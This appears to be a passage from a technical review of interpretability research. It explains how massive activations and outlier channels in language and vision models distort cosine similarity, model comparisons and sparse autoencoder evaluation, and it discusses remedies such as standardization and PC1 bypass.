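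The 12.2% average is somewhat optimistic, because it uses whichever of 11 scores worked best for each model on the same questions, but the averages on two other benchmarks were higher (14% and 21%). Different heads are inactive on different inputs, so the result doesn't mean that we could permanently delete 12% of them. The tests also covered only multiple-choice questions and not generating longer texts, where one bad token can affect everything after it.

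These numbers are far below the sink ratios in earlier sections. The sink ratio reached 99% in LLaMA3-8B, but only 17% of the heads in the closely related LLaMA-3.1-8B could be zeroed with little loss in performance. The MMLU prompts were much longer than the 64-token texts that Gu and colleagues used, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a head can count as a sink head while putting up to 70% of its attention on other tokens, so the sink ratio doesn't measure the share of inactive heads.

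### A few channels can determine cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two vectors *u* and *v* is a sum with one term per channel:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + … + *u_d v_d*) / (‖*u*‖ × ‖*v*‖)

A channel with very large values can outweigh all the others in a cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel found this in practice and called such channels rogue dimensions (*All Bark and No Bite*, 2021). In two late layers of XLNet, an early language model, a single channel out of 768 accounted for more than 99% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens.

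In XLNet's final layer, the most dominant channel averaged 180. The other 767 channels averaged about zero, with a standard deviation of 0.77, so together they add 767 × 0.77² ≈ 455 to a vector's squared length. Two tokens with 180 in the dominant channel and exactly opposite values in all the others would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.97, much as in the earlier example with a value of 3,000.

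Now take two tokens that are identical in those 767 channels, but have 180 and 50 in the large one. Their similarity is

(180 × 50 + 455) / (√(180² + 455) × √(50² + 455)) ≈ 0.96

The second pair gets a lower score, although it agrees in every channel but one.

Timkey and van Schijndel measured this effect on 500,000 pairs of tokens. They removed the one or three channels that contributed most to the cosine similarities, recomputed the similarities, and checked how much of the variation in the original similarities was still explained by the new ones. The table gives the results for each model's final layer. For comparison, it also includes word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector.

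| Model | One channel removed | Three channels removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82% | 23% |
| RoBERTa | 57% | 30% |
| BERT | 21% | 21% |
| XLNet | 3% | 2% |
| Word2vec | 99.8% | 99.3% |

Their preferred remedy is to standardize each channel. For a large sample of tokens, compute the channel's mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, then replace each value *x* with

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

Every channel then has the same average influence. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because the rogue channels there also vary a lot.

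Standardization brought the similarities closer to human ratings of word similarity in all but the early layers of BERT. Before standardization, the models' final layers seemed to have lost much of the information about word meaning, but afterward they did about as well as the middle layers.

### Averages over tokens and comparisons between models

Massive activations can also make one token dominate the average of a text's token vectors. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens, the first token's vector has length 2,000, and the others have length 10. The other nine can change the direction of the average by at most 2.6 degrees. If the first token's vector is the same in every sentence, the averages of any two such sentences have a cosine similarity above 0.99.

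*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) averaged token vectors to represent words and phrases. Almost any two words had a similarity of about 1.000, even if they were unrelated. Leaving out the first position solved the problem.

Outlier tokens are highly similar only if their large values are in the same channels. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) makes this point about image models, where outlier tokens from different images are much more similar to each other than ordinary tokens are.

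Leaving out the first token does not always help. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the variation in a model's vectors lies along PC1, the direction in which they vary most. Leaving out the first token lowered this share from 97% to 3% in LLaMA-3.1-8B, but it was still 99.7% in Qwen2.5-7B. It is therefore worth checking whether a few channels or one direction still dominate after the correction.

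Outliers can also distort comparisons between models. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Cárdenas Piepereit used it to compare the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5. CKA was about 0.01 for the trained models and 0.81 for versions with random weights, which would suggest that training made the models less similar. A measure based only on which inputs are nearest neighbors showed the opposite, with scores of 0.18–0.30 for the trained models and 0.05–0.06 for the random versions. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the low CKA to a few very large channels, but did not test this by removing them.

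*LastOPD* (2026) compares the layers of two models with CKA, then repeats the comparison without the largest 1% of each model's channels. This is a sensible precaution, especially for related models. Two of the models in the study share 93% of their largest channels, so they could look similar mainly because of their outliers.

### When the model depends on the outliers

Standardizing a copy of the vectors to compare them does not affect the model's predictions, but removing sinks or outliers from the model itself can. In earlier experiments, LLaMA2-7B failed without its massive activations, and BERT became much worse when researchers zeroed two channels. When Cárdenas Piepereit inserted vectors from one model into another, replacing the vector at the first position ruined the generated text, so the final experiments replaced the one at the end of the prompt.

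A sink's value vector can matter even when it is small. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually shrank the first token's value to zero in layers 2 to 30 of LLaMA-3.1-8B, perplexity rose steadily. The first token's value had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 with other tokens' values, while those values had a similarity of about 0.2 with each other. The sink's value therefore cancels part of what the ordinary values have in common. Cunningham and Muça Cirone conclude that sinks actively suppress information.

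The experiment shows that the trained model depends on this value. It doesn't show that every model needs one like it, since the small models that Gu and colleagues trained with a zero-valued extra key did as well as ordinary ones.

Outlier channels can also be useful. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) studied channels in the last layer that have extreme values for most inputs. Models that kept only these channels predicted just a few very common words. The channels therefore seem to make frequent words more likely, which is a reasonable default when the context gives little help.

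Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing the channels that dominated cosine similarity in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the models' predictions. In BERT, the channels that dominated similarity also had more influence on predictions. A channel's effect on cosine similarity is therefore not a reliable guide to its importance. The only way to determine its importance is to remove the channel and measure how the model's predictions change.

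## How massive activations distort sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that breaks a model's internal vectors into parts that are meant to be interpretable. Single neurons can be hard to interpret because one may respond to several unrelated things. An SAE instead learns thousands of directions, called features, and rebuilds each vector as a sum of a few of them. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet.

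Safety researchers use SAEs because a model's answers don't always reveal which concepts it used to produce them. With reliable features, researchers can trace how a model reaches an answer or find cues that a classifier should not rely on. But Delisle and Tan show that massive activations distort the two scores commonly used to judge SAEs and their features.

### How an SAE works and how researchers score it

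For a vector *x*, a common type of SAE computes a list of activations *z*, one for each feature, and a rebuilt vector *x̂*:

*z* = TopK(ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)), *x̂* = *Dz* + *c*

*E*, *D*, *b* and *c* are learned. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and TopK keeps only the *k* largest activations. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature and has length 1. Training makes *x̂* as close to *x* as possible. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on GPT-2, which has 768 channels. Their SAEs had 3,072 features, at most 64 of which could be active at any token.

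The first score is the variance explained, which measures how well the SAE rebuilds the vectors. If *m* is the average vector,

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²) / (average of ‖*x* − *m*‖²)

The second score measures how much the model depends on one feature. Researchers replace the model's vectors with the autoencoder's reconstructions, set one feature's activation to zero, and record how much the loss rises. In GPT-2, removing a single feature can raise perplexity by 17%. Researchers often rank features by this score and study the highest-ranked ones.

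### Why a high score can hide large errors

Delisle and Tan studied ten language models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. In their middle layers, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lies along PC1, the direction in which the vectors vary most, because a few very long vectors outweigh all the others. These long vectors also cause the low entropy in these layers.

This pattern comes from training. In Pythia-160M, PC1 accounts for about 93% of the variance in the middle layers, compared with 4% to 5% in versions of the model with random weights.

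The variance explained can be split into a part along PC1 and a part outside it. Let *w* be PC1's share of the variance. The total share that the SAE fails to explain is

total error = *w* × (error along PC1) + (1 − *w*) × (error outside PC1)

SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. This leaves

error outside PC1 ≈ total error / (1 − *w*)

If *w* is 0.97, the fraction of variance left unexplained is about 33 times as large outside PC1 as it is overall. An SAE that explains 99% of the total variance would then miss about a third of the variance outside PC1. The measured ratios matched this formula to within 0.2%.

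| Model | PC1's share of variance | Variance explained, total | Variance explained, outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 67.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 85.9% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 74.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.1% | 77.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 79.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 78.3% |

The SAE for Qwen2.5-7B has the best total score of the six but the worst score when PC1 is excluded, missing 33% of the remaining variance. Total scores are therefore a poor way to compare SAEs trained on different models.

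Delisle and Tan call the variance outside PC1 "content", and PC1 itself seems to carry little content. Classifiers that used only PC1 did little better than guessing at tasks such as recognizing the topic of a news story, and removing PC1 from the full vectors barely changed accuracy. The model still needs PC1, however. Fixing it at its average value in LLaMA-3.1-8B raised perplexity from about 13 to 100, while using the average for each token position did not raise perplexity at all. PC1 therefore seems to act as a fixed signal at each position in that model, much like the massive activations that could be replaced with their averages in LLaMA2-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, using the average for each position still raised perplexity from 13 to about 85.

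*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 99.78% of variance explained for image patches and concludes that the SAE preserves most of the information. That conclusion is fair if no single direction dominates the variance. But if PC1 held 99% of the variance and the SAE rebuilt it perfectly, then by the same formula the SAE would miss 22% of the remaining variance.

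### Why each training run builds PC1 from different features

An SAE could reconstruct PC1 with a single feature that points along it, or equally well with several features at an angle to it whose perpendicular components cancel.

Suppose a token has a value of 3,000 along PC1, and two features are each tilted 60 degrees away from PC1 in opposite directions. With an activation of 3,000, each feature contributes 1,500 along PC1 and about 2,600 sideways. The sideways parts cancel, and the sum is exactly 3,000 along PC1. Other tilt angles and other directions perpendicular to PC1 also work, so there are infinitely many exact solutions. TopK limits how many features are active but not how large their activations are, so it does not favor any of them. The solution a training run reaches depends on its random starting weights.

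This also explains why such features look important. If we remove one of the two, the sideways part of the other no longer cancels, and the rebuilt vector is off by about 2,600 in a direction absent from the original. Removing both causes no sideways error. The damage from removing one feature can therefore be large even if the model doesn't use that feature's direction.

Delisle and Tan tested this by removing only the part perpendicular to PC1 from each of the 50 most important features, which left PC1 intact. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and two Pythia models, this did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature. In LLaMA-3.1-8B it did 71% as much, so losing part of PC1 seems to matter more there.

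To check whether features recur, they trained several SAEs on the same model from different random starting points. They counted a feature as shared if another run had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Features fell into three groups according to their squared cosine with PC1:

- Below about 0.01, features recurred at the normal rate for their model.
- In an intermediate range starting at 0.01 to 0.03, almost none recurred (0% to 2.6%). Delisle and Tan call these features tiles. Each model had 38 to 106 of them, about 1% of the features in use.
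- Above 0.6, every feature recurred, but half of the models had no such feature.

In the worst-affected models, the tiles make up most of the features ranked highest by importance. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

### How this fits earlier work on unstable features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, had already found that only 30% of the features of a large SAE for Llama 3 8B were shared between training runs on the same data. They concluded that an SAE's features are a useful way to divide up a model's vectors rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

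Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that features which recur in nearly every run matter more. Removing a random set of recurring features did far more harm than removing four times as many unstable ones. This seems to contradict Delisle and Tan, but they looked at the 50 features that do the most damage when removed individually, not the average effect of random sets. Across all features, Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and recurrence (0.11 to 0.19), which reverses only among the most important features.

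Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features from different runs cover much the same region of the vector space, although the individual features differ. Each run seems to divide a shared region in its own way. PC1 is an extreme case, because the region the SAEs have to reconstruct is a single line.

The ranking also depends on how researchers remove a feature. When Delisle and Tan replaced each nonzero activation with another nonzero value of the same feature instead of zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 features recurred, but only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's did. Setting features to zero therefore causes much of the problem in some models, but not all.

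### A penalty on large activations

If tiles exist because TopK ignores the size of activations, a penalty on size should make the important features recur. In the example above, the two tilted features need a total activation of 6,000, whereas one feature along PC1 needs 3,000. Delisle and Tan therefore added a penalty of *β* times the sum of all activations to the training loss for GPT-2.

| *β* | Top 50 features that recur | Average number of active features | Error outside PC1 |
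|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 64.0 | 13.9% |
| 0.03 | 14.8% | 64.0 | 13.9% |
| 0.1 | 52.1% | 63.8 | 13.9% |
| 0.3 | 94.9% | 63.5 | 13.9% |

This is strong evidence that the missing penalty is responsible, since almost nothing else changed. However, the number of features with intermediate alignment rose from 65 to about 1,300, and they still made up 73% of the top 50, whereas from the simple example we would expect one aligned feature to replace the tiles. Most of these intermediate features now recurred, so the penalty seems to make different runs settle on the same combination of tilted features.

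The type of SAE matters for the same reason. An older type has no TopK step and instead keeps most features inactive by penalizing the sum of activations. In every model tested, 95% to 100% of its top 50 features recurred. Gerasimov and colleagues likewise found almost no unstable features in such SAEs, but these SAEs explained less of the variance than TopK SAEs with a similar number of active features (83% against 89%). The small penalty that Delisle and Tan added to TopK avoids this drop in explained variance.

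They also tried initializing one feature in the direction of PC1. With this change, the typical number of tiles in GPT-2 fell from 65 to one and 68% of the top 50 recurred, but the error outside PC1 rose from 14.9% to 16.5%.

### Training with PC1 set aside

The main repair that Delisle and Tan propose, PC1 bypass, leaves the type of SAE unchanged:

1. Find PC1 from a sample of the model's vectors.
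2. Subtract each vector's component along PC1.
3. Train the SAE on what remains.
4. Add the component back before returning the rebuilt vector to the model.

The model keeps the large signal that it needs, and the SAE no longer has to reconstruct it. For existing SAEs, a simpler fix is to omit from the importance ranking every feature whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01. This excludes 0.7% to 3.9% of the features in use.

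The table shows how many features recur in another run.

| Model | All features | Top 50 | Top 50, aligned features excluded | Top 50, PC1 bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 47% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 63% | 6% | 90% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48% | 6% | 95% | 99.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 66% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58% | 87% | 96% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 92% | 92% | 94.5% |

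Removing the features that replace the tiles at the top does far less damage. Removing one of GPT-2's original top 50 features raised perplexity by about 10% on average, compared with 1.3% after the exclusion. Most of the original increase is therefore weak evidence of which concepts GPT-2 depends on.

Bypass also improves the SAE itself, but usually only slightly. The error outside PC1 fell by a third in Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the model's vectors with reconstructions raised perplexity by 12% with the ordinary SAE and 7% with bypass. Part of the reason is that an ordinary SAE uses nearly all its capacity to represent PC1 at tokens with massive activations. In three models, about 63 of the 64 active features there were aligned with PC1.

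Bypass has a small advantage in this comparison because it stores one extra number per token for PC1. When Delisle and Tan reduced the active features to 63 to compensate, bypass kept 99% of its gain in Qwen2.5-7B and 68% to 80% in three other models.

### Are the repaired features more useful?

Features can recur without being useful, so Delisle and Tan ran three further tests. The first was steering, which means changing a model's behavior by editing its features. They copied the activations of five features from a sentence with a plural subject into a version with a singular subject. The edit succeeded if the model's preference switched from "is" to "are", and if copying from a version in which only some other noun had changed left the preference as it was.

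| Model | Original top 50 | Aligned features excluded | PC1 bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

The original top 50 were useless for this task in four of the five models. The repairs helped in three of those four, but success rates stayed low in every model except Pythia-1.4B. In a second version of the test, which edited the rebuilt vectors instead, the repairs raised the success rate to 26–34% in GPT-2 and 67% in Pythia-1.4B, but it stayed at zero in Pythia-6.9B. Neither repair helped much on a harder task, working out which of two people receives something. GPT-2's success rate rose from 0.4% to at most 12%, and no other model exceeded 4%.

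The second test was automated explanation. One language model wrote a description of each feature, and another used it to predict which new texts would activate the feature. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. For the 100 most important features, bypass raised the score from 0.55 to 0.73 in Pythia-1.4B and from 0.52 to 0.72 in Qwen2.5-7B, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.74 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and from 0.80 to 0.76 in Gemma-2-2B. LLaMA's tiles are active almost only at the BOS token, a pattern that is easy to describe and predict, so the lower score may not mean that the new features are worse.

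The third test, probing, used classifiers with 20 features to recognize things like sentiment or news topics. Their performance changed by less than one percentage point on average in every model. This makes sense because Delisle and Tan chose these features by how well they predicted the label, and tiles would rarely qualify. The share of all features that recur also stayed between 44% and 68% with or without bypass. The distortion therefore mainly affects work that selects features by the damage their removal causes.

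### Which models and SAEs are affected

The tables show that Gemma 2 is hardly affected. The effect also depends on the layer. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 explains only 11% of the variance, 96% of the top 50 features recurred without repair.

Leaving out the first token is a simpler remedy, but it works only where the massive activations are mostly at that token, as in LLaMA-3.1-8B but not Qwen2.5-7B. It lowered PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2, but the share stayed at 92% in Pythia-1.4B. Even in LLaMA-3.1-8B, the remedy depends on the BOS token. When the input had no BOS token, PC1 still accounted for 91% of the variance after Delisle and Tan left out the first token.

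The problem may be at its worst in their own SAEs, which used texts of at most 128 tokens. First tokens make up a larger share of short texts, and so account for more of the variance. For a publicly released Pythia-160M SAE, the error outside PC1 was 8.1 times the total error with 128-token texts, 3.0 times with 512 tokens and 1.5 times with about 2,000.

Among other released SAEs, the ratio depends largely on how the developers prepared the vectors:

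- **Gemma Scope 2**, from Google, has a typical ratio of 2.1.
- **OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs** have a ratio of 1.03, because they rescale every vector to the same length first. For one of them, the ratio is 10.9 when measured on the original vectors.
- **Qwen Scope** has ratios above 90 in early and middle layers if every token counts. Its developers left extremely long vectors out of training. Leaving out the longest 0.8% in the evaluation as well brings the ratio down to about 1.03.
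- **Gemma Scope and Llama Scope** have typical ratios between 1.02 and 1.05.

So the total score is already a reasonable guide for some widely used SAEs. These comparisons cover only the hidden error. Researchers would need to train each SAE several times to find out whether the most important features recur.

Image models can have the same problem. In the base-size DINOv2, PC1 held 96% of the variance among patches after layer 8. An SAE missed only 1.3% of the total variance but 34% of the variance outside PC1. In a version trained with registers, PC1 held only 4% of the variance, and the SAE missed 43% of the total variance and 44% of the variance outside PC1. The SAE's total error was therefore 33 times higher for the model with registers, although the errors outside PC1 were much closer. Bypass helped little in the model without registers, lowering the error outside PC1 from 34.3% to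 33.3%.

The longest patch vector in this model was 57 times the median length. Darcet and colleagues found no high-norm patches in models of this size, but they examined the final output, so the long vectors may exist only in the middle layers.

Another way to keep outliers apart is to train a separate SAE for each kind of token. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) does this for registers, high-norm patches and ordinary patches in DINOv2, and rescales each group separately. This keeps the longest vectors from dominating training for the ordinary-patch SAE. But it makes features harder to compare across groups, since each SAE learns its own set of features.

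### Dense features are not always errors

Discarding every feature that looks odd would be a mistake. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied dense features, which are active at more than 10% of tokens although SAEs are supposed to produce rarely active ones. Many researchers suspected these features were by-products of training.

To test this, they removed the directions of all dense features from the vectors at layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B and trained a new SAE on what remained. It learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared again. The dense features therefore reflect something in the model's vectors rather than only an artifact of SAE training.

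Some of these features have a recognizable role. A few track how far a token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others make next words that begin with a certain letter more likely. One feature in layer 25 affects how confident the model's predictions are. Removing it changed the spread of the predicted probabilities, and the effect was much smaller when the researchers held the RMSNorm scale fixed. This fits the Qwen team's idea that models use large values to rescale the rest of a vector.

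Dense features often come in pairs that point in opposite directions, so together they cover both directions along one line. In Gemma-2-2B, one such pair reconstructs most of PC1. Delisle and Tan also found two features closely aligned with PC1 in that model, and these recurred in every run. A feature aligned with PC1 can therefore be a stable description of a real signal, unlike a tile. Excluding all aligned features from a ranking removes these stable features along with the tiles, which is fine for finding concepts but not for studying how the model uses its sinks. Checking whether a feature recurs in a second run would tell the two kinds apart.

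Sun, Stolfo and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features they found, and they acknowledge that some may be noisy mixtures of ordinary ones. The retraining test shows that the directions exist in the model, but not that the model uses each of them.

### Scoring features by direction instead of length

PC1 bypass removes one direction, but a token with a long vector can also distort an SAE in other ways. An SAE scores a feature by the dot product of the feature's encoder weights *u* with the vector *x*, which equals ‖*u*‖ × ‖*x*‖ × cos(*u*, *x*). Doubling the length of *x* therefore doubles every score. The model uses a normalized copy of *x*, so the SAE responds to a difference in length that has little effect on the model. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, confirmed this by exchanging either the lengths or the directions of random pairs of vectors. Exchanging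 directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as exchanging lengths.

They therefore replaced the score with one in which training decides how much length matters. Leaving out a constant factor and a bias, it is

score = ‖*x*‖*ᵃ* × cos(*u*, *x*)

With *a* = 1, this is the usual score for weights of length 1, and with *a* = 0, length has no effect. In Qwen3-8B, the learned value of *a* was about 0.26, so a vector 100 times longer gets a score only about 3.3 times higher.

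The new SAEs explained as much variance as ordinary ones, about 77%, but more of their features matched concepts that people recognize. Classifiers that used only the single best feature reached 81.3% accuracy on average, compared with 66.7% with ordinary SAEs. Most features in the ordinary SAE had no counterpart in the new one, and 86% of these features' activations occurred at the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors.

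This gain is compatible with the finding that PC1 bypass hardly affects probing if differences in vector length among ordinary tokens matter more for probing than massive activations do. That may be the case, because the longest quarter includes many more tokens than the 1% to 3% that Delisle and Tan counted as having very long vectors. The two studies also used different SAEs and classification tasks, so only a direct comparison could show whether this explanation is right.

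The 77% is a total score, so it doesn't show that the two kinds of SAE reconstruct the variance outside PC1 equally well. The advantage was only 3.4 percentage points in Gemma-2-2B, and ordinary SAEs did 3.5 points better at detecting sentiment in Qwen3-8B. The new score lost its advantage in the deep layers of three models with LayerNorm. Naihin and Stambler suggest that length still carries some information in those layers, but they have not tested this directly.
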